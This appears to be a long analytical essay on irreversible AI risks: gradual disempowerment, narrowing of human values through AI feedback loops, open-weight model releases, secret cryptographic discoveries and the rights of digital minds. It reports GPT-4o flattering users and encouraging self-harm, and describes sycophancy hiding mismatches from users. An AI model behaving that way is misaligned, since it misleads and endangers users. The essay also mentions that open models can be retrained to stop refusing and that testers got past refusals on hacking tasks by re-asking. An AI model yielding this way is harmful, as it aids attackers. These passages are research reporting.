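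Aviation has the longest record of automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual flying skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do next. Supervising an AI system or taking over from it would require the same skills that weaken in these pilots.

All these studies cover a few years at most, and the people in them could still learn from colleagues who had kept the skill, so they can't show whether a whole society could lose a skill permanently. That would probably happen only if the last experts retired without training anyone. Recovering the skill would then depend on written records and on whether AI systems would teach it.

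### Why institutions serve people

Organisations can lose skills too. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that keep moving their experts from long-term planning to the latest crisis. Eventually they have too few experts to challenge AI systems' decisions, and rebuilding the expertise would take more resources than they are willing to commit. In the simulation, institutions reach this point in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from Sahoo's assumptions, not data from real institutions.

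*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if they stayed as skilled as ever. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them. An employer must offer wages that somebody will accept, and a government that ruins its citizens also ruins its tax base. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underestimate because no society has ever been without it.

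They expect AI to weaken it in three areas at once.

- **The economy.** About 60% of the output of the United States has gone to pay for labour for more than a century, and consumers' spending makes up around 70% of it. If AI does most of the work, people will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what they want.
- **Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could produce ideas and pass them on to one another, which would remove that limit.
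- **Government.** Even a dictator needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could do the work of all three and supply most of the revenue.

Competition could cause people to lose influence even if no AI system seeks power and nobody plans it. If AI manages better than people do, a company that insists on human managers will lose customers to one that doesn't. A country that keeps people in charge of its army may fear falling behind a rival that relies on AI. Each decision to rely on AI could be sensible for whoever makes it, even if almost nobody wants the overall result.

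### From wages to votes and back

Losing influence in one of the three areas can also cause people to lose it in another.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and what workers buy. A long general strike would bankrupt it, so it keeps most people reasonably content. Companies then begin to replace workers with AI. Wages fall, and the government replaces the lost revenue by taxing AI profits, until that tax supplies 80% of its revenue. It uses some of the money to pay every citizen an income.

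Citizens now depend more on the government, while it depends less on them. When AI companies ask it to relax the rules that reserve certain jobs for people, many citizens object. But a strike would no longer cost the government much, and losing the companies' taxes would ruin it, so it relaxes the rules. Companies then replace more workers, and their share of tax revenue rises to 90%, which gives them more bargaining power the next time they ask for something.

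Paying people an income makes them depend on a government over which they are losing influence, so it doesn't break the loop. Giving them shares in AI companies might help, but Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when the economy changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

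The evidence for the political part of the argument comes mainly from rentier states, whose governments rely on income from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. But this effect isn't inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Norwegians also still work and pay taxes, so their government has always depended on them.

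### When would the loss be existential?

Kulveit and colleagues call it an existential catastrophe if people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence what happens. In the worst version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford food even though the economy is booming. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

In a milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. Governments still hold elections, but AI systems draft the laws and advise the politicians who pass them. Human art flourishes, perhaps more than ever, but AI produces most culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence on the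 states around them.

Kulveit and colleagues say the cultural version is not obviously bad in itself. But they consider the economic version, in which nearly all economic activity ends up serving purposes that mean nothing to people, an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's standard of living falls.

A permanent loss of influence could stop well short of that point. People might keep full control of their own towns, schools and courts but lose all say over what happens in space. They might permanently keep a quarter of the world's resources, or lose control in some countries and not in others. Whether these outcomes are existential catastrophes depends partly on what the AI systems do with their share, as with other kinds of disempowerment.

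### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks scenarios like this one leave out resistance, even though disruptive technology has often provoked revolts. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already begun. For example, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier displaced workers did.

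He also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections, China's government controls its economy tightly, and the United States mostly leaves companies alone. People are therefore more likely to lose influence in some places than worldwide. Warnings could also help prevent this loss. If enough people expect AI to take away their influence, they may force governments to restrict it long before it could do so.

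Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They accept that people might notice what is happening and try to stop it, but expect AI companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They also argue that AI could help governments predict and suppress protests. If only some countries restrict AI, the most powerful economies may end up as those whose people have the least influence, and competition may push the other countries to drop their restrictions.

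The machine-breakers in Jedlička's examples lost, and he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that people could still lose control of AI permanently. His argument gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a violent and uneven decline could have the same result.

The two sides disagree most about whether a country that limits AI can keep doing so. If it can, resistance in a few places could preserve human influence there indefinitely, and other countries could follow. If it can't, each success will probably be temporary. The answer may depend on whether countries that restrict AI can still defend themselves and can reach agreements with those that don't.

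### Signs of dependence and of reversal

Some American labour statistics fit the early part of the loop. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs*, a November 2026 Axios article. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report describes AI only as a possible cause.

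These numbers are far too small to show that the economy needs people less. The jobs added elsewhere outnumber those lost by about six to one. The lack of hiring may matter more for skills. If companies stop hiring beginners, there will be fewer experts in twenty years, even if AI never replaces an expert directly. Kulveit and colleagues predict something similar because companies and workers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to take over.

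Companies can also come to depend on a particular supplier's AI. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that, in November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese AI models that would take years to remove. That would make the change slow and costly to undo, but not irreversible. The chairs also want companies to switch to American models, but even if every company did, they would depend on AI as much as before.

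Public authorities can still reverse the adoption of AI, at least early on and in places they control. In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

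A company would find it harder to do the same. A school won't go bankrupt if its students write more slowly, and its purpose is to teach skills, so it has a reason to make them practise. The bans can't stop students from using AI at home, but they could preserve some of the skills that a later, wider reversal would need.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence without choosing to. In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give up influence on purpose. Axios reported the dispute in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to the summary of that report in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), some people at Anthropic believe that sufficiently advanced AI could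 eventually take over some decisions from people.

Two leaders of rival companies, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*.

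The dispute gives Jedlička some support, since it shows that companies building the most advanced AI see an advantage in promising to keep people in charge. But such promises are easy to make, and all three companies are still building systems that do more and more of people's work. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's AI wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Amodei has also said that AI's ability to improve itself may need limits.

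Castro points out that the industry is finding it hard to separate whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work and make more decisions on their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that giving machines more work and more decisions can lead to them governing people. For example, a minister might ask an AI system to draft each law, estimate its effects and summarise the public's objections. She would still have the right to reject a draft, but nobody left on her staff could write another.

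## Could AI narrow what people believe and value?

People could stop thinking of alternatives even if they keep their skills and their right to decide. Suppose citizens who dislike the star-system treaty ask AI assistants how else governments could have divided the star systems. The assistants learned from text that people wrote under the treaty, so they mostly suggest small changes to wealth-based shares. The citizens repeat these suggestions in speeches and articles, which developers use to train the next assistants. Each year fewer people think of equal shares, even though nobody has banned the idea.

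Models learn from human text, people take up what the models say, and later models learn from those people, which creates a feedback loop. People can take up a model's ideas when they write with it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones AI offers.

AI systems seem to favour familiar ideas rather than pass on every idea in proportion, so the loop could narrow what people believe and value. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI repeatedly described an image and then generated a new one from the description. The results converged on bland stock images, even though nobody had retrained the systems. One series began with a prime minister under stress and ended with an empty, expensively furnished room.

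### A model of mutual trust

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loop could make a whole population permanently confident of something false. In its mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI combines all the estimates and announces the result, which each person combines with their own measurements.

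People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates, so they count their own evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

Suppose there are *N* − 1 people. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other side, and 1 means trusting it as much as oneself. One unit of confidence in the AI adds λ₂ to each person's confidence, and the AI gets back λ₁λ₂ from each of them, or

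(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

in total. Below 1, the echo dies away and everyone approaches the truth. Above 1, it grows with every round. New measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they soon count for almost nothing, and the group settles on a number that depends on its early errors. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

That low threshold assumes that the AI gives each person the same weight however many people there are. If it divided a fixed amount of attention among them, so that λ₁ was 1/(*N* − 1), the threshold would be λ₂ = 1. To exceed it, people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows.

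In the model, any estimate other than the exact truth also counts as false. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the equations imply that the final estimate's error would typically be only about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because the group combines many measurements before it stops learning. Such a group would be in more danger if the right answer later changed.

### Simulated and real conversations

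Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's opinions, and the simulated people consulted it and revised their views. Opinions on all four topics, which included population decline and campaign finance, converged near one extreme. On one topic, the simulated people began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly all agreed.

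This is weak evidence about humans. The participants were copies of the same model and were told to trust the expert. They also received no new evidence, which Qiu and colleagues say simulations should include.

Their third test used 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They arranged the concepts from these conversations in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

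| Comparison | Diversity of these concepts in users' messages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 over the year | Fell |
| GPT-3.5 over the year | Rose |
| Trend after each of three model updates | Turned downward each time |
| The same heavy users before and after updates | Fell, but not quite significantly (*p* = 0.07) |

The downward turns are the best evidence for the loop, since each new version had been trained on more recent human data. But a new version also has different abilities, which might change what people use it for. Qiu and colleagues don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. They also measured what people wrote about rather than what people believed, and someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may have the same faith as before.

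### Assistants that hold people to their past

A different kind of narrowing could happen if everyone had an assistant that suited them perfectly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, in a society whose conditions keep changing. It represents each person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space.

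Three points matter for each person: *V*, the values the person holds now; *M*, the assistant's picture of those values; and *E*, the values that would work best in current conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the equations are

d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*).

A person learns from their circumstances at rate *w*, which moves their values towards *E*. The assistant updates its picture of the person at rate λ, so the picture is always slightly out of date. The assistant pulls the person back towards this earlier version of themselves with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on its user.

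If *E* moves at a constant speed, people eventually follow it with a fixed delay of (α + λ)/(λ*w*) steps. The table uses *w* = 0.05, the simulation's default.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | People's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps |

A strong, slow-learning assistant makes people's values six times as outdated as they would otherwise be, but their values still change as fast as everyone else's.

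Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. People whose assistants had little influence soon adapted. At α = 0.5, people seemed stuck, but the simulation ended 120 steps after the change. In the basic equations, people always catch up eventually if they learn from their circumstances at all and their assistants keep updating. With the default settings and α = 0.5, the remaining gap halves about every 89 steps, compared with every 14 steps without AI.

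People might not notice the problem, because they judge an assistant by how well it matches them. If person and assistant fall behind together, the match stays good and the person keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with users, makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch that develops. In the equations, heavy use only makes people suffer more from the assistant's outdated decisions. In reality, it would probably also increase the pull on their values.

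Developers could weaken the effect by making assistants update their picture of the user faster, or by making them reduce their influence when the user is struggling to adapt. In the simulations, the second change worked best when combined with the first, because an assistant that only reduced its influence kept its old picture of the user and later pulled the user back towards it.

Real assistants couldn't measure how far someone is from the values that suit current conditions, so developers would need an indirect sign of that distance. The model also assumes that moving towards those values is good. Tomašev and colleagues accept that society might be moving towards weaker human rights. In that case, an assistant that held people to their old values could be protective.

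In one version of the model, institutions also follow public opinion, so when people adapt slowly, the conditions they are adapting to change more slowly too. If institutions respond as fast as people learn (both at 0.05) and λ is 0.1, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, even when assistants have no influence. The fraction falls to a third at α = 0.1 and a seventh at α = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", although society slows down without stopping.

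### Does AI make people's work more alike?

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024) found that story ideas from AI made short stories better but more alike.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with or without AI. Work done with AI was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation (*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) gives the figure as 0.334). The effect was largest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was smaller in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip.

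Outside the laboratory, petitions also became more alike after a petition website introduced an AI writing tool in some countries. The average similarity between petitions in those countries rose by 23%, or 0.056 from a starting level of 0.240, according to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025).

Other studies found no overall narrowing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly chose some of their 211 students and let them use AI while studying a topic and writing an essay. Graders rated these students' essays 0.34 standard deviations higher than the other students' essays, and they were no more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) examined 6,875 essays and found that AI made their cohesion more uniform but increased their range of perspectives.

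How people use AI may explain much of the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, only 9% of the AI users mainly had it do the work for them, while 61% worked with it, for instance by asking it to explain things. In another randomised trial, reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by heavy AI users formed a separate cluster, while essays by people who used AI for advice or as a search engine were closer to those written without it.

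### Does AI make opinions more alike?

AI can change opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), which covers 4,088 conversations about public policy, about 44% of participants said talking to AI had changed their views. On average, participants' opinions tended to move in the same directions as those of people in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue in an organised way. So opinions can become more alike because people have learned something, and this kind of narrowing may be an improvement.

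The effects also depend on which side people argue and how extreme their views are. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) asked people to argue either for or against their own view. Those who argued for their own view moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side with AI than without it. AI made no such difference for those who argued against their own view. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) tested 336 people and found that chatbots with a political stance changed attitudes overall, but people with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them.

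The feedback loop depends on what happens when opinions spread through a group, and there is much less evidence on this. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks of people, of AI systems, and of both. The all-human network ended with the most varied opinions, and negative opinions disappeared from the mixed one. But the experimenters ran the human and mixed networks only once each, so the differences could be due to chance.

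### Would competing models preserve variety?

If different companies' models gave different advice, people could avoid being limited to the tendencies of any one model. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found limited variety across models. The researchers gave 25 models open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71–82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

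*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same question will be fairly similar. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of repetition. The original answers passed that level two to three times as often, so answering the same question explains much of the similarity but not all of it.

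Neither team compared the models with people, but Wenger and Kenett did. They gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, and the chatbots' answers were significantly more alike than the people's (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). So competition between companies doesn't guarantee variety, perhaps because they train their models on much the same text.

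But the models can still give less common answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models. About 80% included a river, while others compared time to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found signs that giving AI a range of personalities also helps, though its sample was too small to confirm this.

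### AI and the direction of science

Science could narrow in a similar way, since researchers build on the methods they already have. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) compares science to a walker who always goes downhill and ends up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. A better theory might exist, but reaching it would mean first climbing out of the valley. Researchers think in familiar ways and use the mathematics they learned as students, and journals and funders reward work that fits these habits.

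Mabrok thinks AI could deepen the valley. If it makes existing methods far more productive, researchers will give up more by abandoning them. AI also learns from the scientific literature, which comes almost entirely from inside the valley. On the other hand, that literature includes forgotten ideas, and AI has no career to protect, so it might consider an approach that researchers dropped because it went out of fashion. I doubt this somewhat because models are so similar. If nearly all of them compare time to a river, they may also favor the same popular theories.

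Mabrok's case studies show that a field can neglect a useful approach for a long time. But nobody knows what the best possible science would look like, so the case studies can't show that today's science as a whole is far from it.

Some of the best evidence that AI can open up research comes from mathematics. Mabrok points to work from 2021 in which AI helped to discover new conjectures, based on patterns that mathematicians hadn't noticed. In the same year, Adam Zsolt Wagner used machine learning to find counterexamples to several conjectures about networks and other finite structures. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied repeatedly.

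These results show that AI can find things human mathematicians had missed, and other researchers can build on them. But people chose the problems the AI worked on. If AI mostly answers questions people already ask, science could advance very fast while the range of questions stays the same or shrinks.

### Would variety return?

Even strong evidence that AI had narrowed what people believe and value wouldn't show that the change was irreversible. Variety would also have to stay low after people changed the AI or stopped using it.

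In both mathematical models, diversity of opinion would recover if people stopped listening to AI. In Qiu and colleagues' model, people keep a separate record of their own measurements, so they would return to their own estimates at once if they all began to ignore the AI. Real people would find this harder, because they often forget where an opinion came from. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people whose assistants lost all influence would close half the remaining gap every 14 steps. In both cases, however, people who trust their AI have no obvious reason to stop listening to it.

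Experiments give mixed results on whether AI's effects last after people stop using it. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had 61 students do creative tasks for a week, about half of them with ChatGPT on five of the days. The ChatGPT users' advantage in creativity disappeared when they lost access, but 30 days later their ideas were still more alike than the other students' (average similarity of 0.39 against 0.33). This was a small study of an early chatbot, and the last test was a single exercise about uses for a sponge. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect, but from only a few studies. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, essays that students wrote without AI a week later showed no trace of AI-generated text, though that doesn't prove their ideas were as varied as before.

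The history of science gives some grounds for optimism over longer periods. William Clifford published a unified algebra for geometry in 1878, but physicists adopted a simpler rival and neglected his system for most of a century. David Hestenes began to revive it in the 1960s. More recently, Haithem Taha built a new theory of how wings produce lift from a nineteenth-century principle that the pioneers of aviation never applied to the problem. Mabrok uses both cases to show how strong scientific habits are, but they also show that an idea can recover from long neglect if somebody wrote it down.

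An idea would be lost for good only if people lost every usable record of it and could never think of it again. This is unlikely for most mathematics, because later generations can rediscover it. A language or a religious tradition is more fragile, because its details depend on a particular history and nobody could work them out again. Keeping archives of text from before AI would help, as would having communities that don't all rely on the same few models.

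However, archiving an idea doesn't make anyone want it. In the treaty example, any citizen could look up the speeches for equal shares from before the signing. Even if those speeches were lost, somebody would probably think of equal shares again. Citizens seem less likely to lose the idea than to read the speeches, ask their assistants about them, and agree that the old beliefs were very strange.

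## Which decisions about AI could not be taken back?

People can lose skills and ideas over decades without anyone deciding that they should. Other losses follow immediately from a decision. Once a company publishes a file, or a parliament gives millions of new citizens the vote, nobody can restore the old situation, except perhaps by doing terrible harm.

### Publishing a model's weights

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can't take them back, because anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own computers and share it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on servers it controlled. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm,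 so OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch or stopped them from sharing the old one.

A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't close the model again afterwards (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Publishing the weights also removes most of the company's protection against misuse. A company that runs its own model can filter requests and ban users, but people who have the weights can leave out the filter and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Retraining one very capable Chinese model in this way takes a few thousand dollars' worth of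 computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Sometimes retraining isn't necessary. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that one open model occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, and that the testers got round this by asking again.

The same permanence has advantages. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can keep patients' data in the building, and no supplier can alter or withdraw the model. Researchers can study how the model works, and small countries depend less on a few foreign companies.

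The danger depends partly on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of ability to measure this gap, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (AISI and Barry) looks at hacking.

| What the test measures | Leading open model tested | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
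| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These comparisons use closed models that companies have announced or released. Companies may have had equally good unannounced models earlier, so the true gap is probably longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also describes US government tests in which Chinese models improved at hacking but stayed behind American ones throughout. Still, the gap is short. In September 2026 an American developer reported that a Chinese open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A company that withholds a dangerous model may therefore delay the danger by less than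 a year, and the least cautious competitor able to build a similar model will decide whether the delay ends.

Nobody can recall the copies of an open model, but people can make them less harmful. AISI treats the months before an open model catches up as time for defenders to repair their systems. Preparing defenses in that time is much harder in biology, because a vaccine takes longer to develop than a software update. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which for now keeps some attackers from using them fully.

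Developers can leave dangerous knowledge out of a model before they publish it. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering the training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological weapons. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it threw out many harmless documents. Another filter, tested on gpt-oss, didn't work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Filtering may be least useful against hacking, because network defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

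Publishing a model's weights is irreversible but would rarely be an existential catastrophe in itself. If a release raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the future would lose about 1% of its expected value by Greaves's formula, far below any threshold she suggests. The release would still be a terrible decision, and if somebody later used the model to cause extinction, it would be one of the causes.

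### Keeping a discovery secret

Knowledge is even harder to take back than model weights, because people can remember it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new cryptographic attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them with little risk.

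In December the company made the opposite choice. On the 2nd, US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had informed the government first, didn't name the algorithms, and are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret.

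The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. But the weaknesses have always been in the mathematics, so programmers can't fix them like a bug. The remedy is to replace the affected methods with the newer US standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

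Secrecy gives other organisations time to replace their encryption too, and the companies can end it whenever they like, whereas they could never take back a published method. But the secrecy probably won't last, because if two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third could too. The joint statement endorses a warning by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies also can't take back their announcement, which told anyone looking for weaknesses that there are some to find. If open models match the companies' unreleased ones within a year or so, many organisations may not have finished replacing their encryption.

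Secrecy also has drawbacks, because nobody outside the companies and the governments they have briefed can tell whether the discoveries break an encryption method or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that people responded with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days. Johnson adds that Anthropic has separately published theoretical weaknesses in two of the algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, but that these weaknesses aren't serious enough for anyone to stop using them.

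Some of the damage may already be irreversible. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. New encryption will protect future messages but not the copies of old ones that a foreign government has stored until it can read them. A government could permanently lose decades of secrets this way, which would be serious but far short of an existential catastrophe.

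### Creating digital minds

Suppose a company runs ten million AI workers, and researchers then find strong evidence that they are conscious. Shutting them down might be mass killing, and keeping them at work without pay might be slavery. The company could have avoided both by not building them, but it no longer has that choice.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021) explain that digital minds could become very numerous because people can make them as fast as they can build computers to run them. Some of these minds might also gain far more well-being than a human from the same resources. They think that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that naively respecting those interests could be a disaster for humanity.

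Giving digital people the vote is the clearest example of a decision that could not be taken back. A country with 50 million human voters might give the vote to a single digital person who is free to copy herself. If she and her copies double in number every week, they will be a majority after 26 weeks, with about 67 million votes. A law to take away their votes would then need their support. A company that could choose the preferences of new digital citizens could win an election by buying enough computers.

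Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) treats this as a reason to rethink voting and the freedom to reproduce together. Parliament could make copies share their original's vote. That seems fair at first, but less so thirty years later, when each copy has her own career and friends but still only a tiny fraction of a vote. The rule also wouldn't cover minds designed from scratch. Alternatively, parliament could reserve a fixed share of seats for digital citizens. If they had 20% of the seats and outnumbered humans nine to one, a human vote would count 36 times as much as a digital one. A limit on copying would keep votes equal, but it would give the state control over who may reproduce. Parliament would have to choose one of these rules before the copies became a majority, because afterwards it would need their consent.

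Refusing legal status can also entrench a wrong. Companies that relied on unpaid digital workers would lose money from any reform and lobby against it. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the slave owners. Enslaved people could describe what had happened to them and rebel, but a developer might design digital workers who never complained, and their silence would look like evidence that nothing was wrong. A later parliament could still grant them rights, so in law a refusal is easier to reverse than a grant. But it couldn't undo any suffering in the meantime or bring back minds that their owners had deleted.

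Pope Leo XIV opposes legal personhood for AI. In October, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). For example, if a hospital's AI wrongly refused somebody treatment, the managers who installed it might blame the AI. He also wants humans to keep overseeing decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

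Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or capable enough of pursuing their own goals to matter morally. They want companies to start assessing their AI systems for signs of either. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024) defend some rights even for AI systems that feel nothing. They think an AI that can't own property or enforce a contract has little to gain from dealing peacefully with people, and that letting it make contracts, hold property and sue would give it a reason to cooperate.

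These positions conflict less than they seem to. The Pope's worry about responsibility is a strong objection to letting a company blame its own product, but a much weaker objection to banning cruelty to digital minds. Many countries protect animals without making them legal persons, and companies are legal persons that own property and can sue but don't vote in national elections. A parliament could therefore protect digital minds from suffering without giving them property or votes, and that protection would be the easiest of the three to repeal. Property would be harder to take back because digital minds who worked quickly and cheaply might soon own enough to influence the government, and votes would let them block a repeal themselves.

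Whether a permanent settlement between humans and digital minds would be an existential catastrophe depends on how they share resources and whether the digital minds are conscious. Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of all resources to digital minds who benefit greatly from them and 0.01% to humanity. A utilitarian would think this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might think it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. But if the digital minds weren't conscious, nearly all the resources would go to beings who couldn't benefit from them, which most definitions would count as an existential catastrophe.

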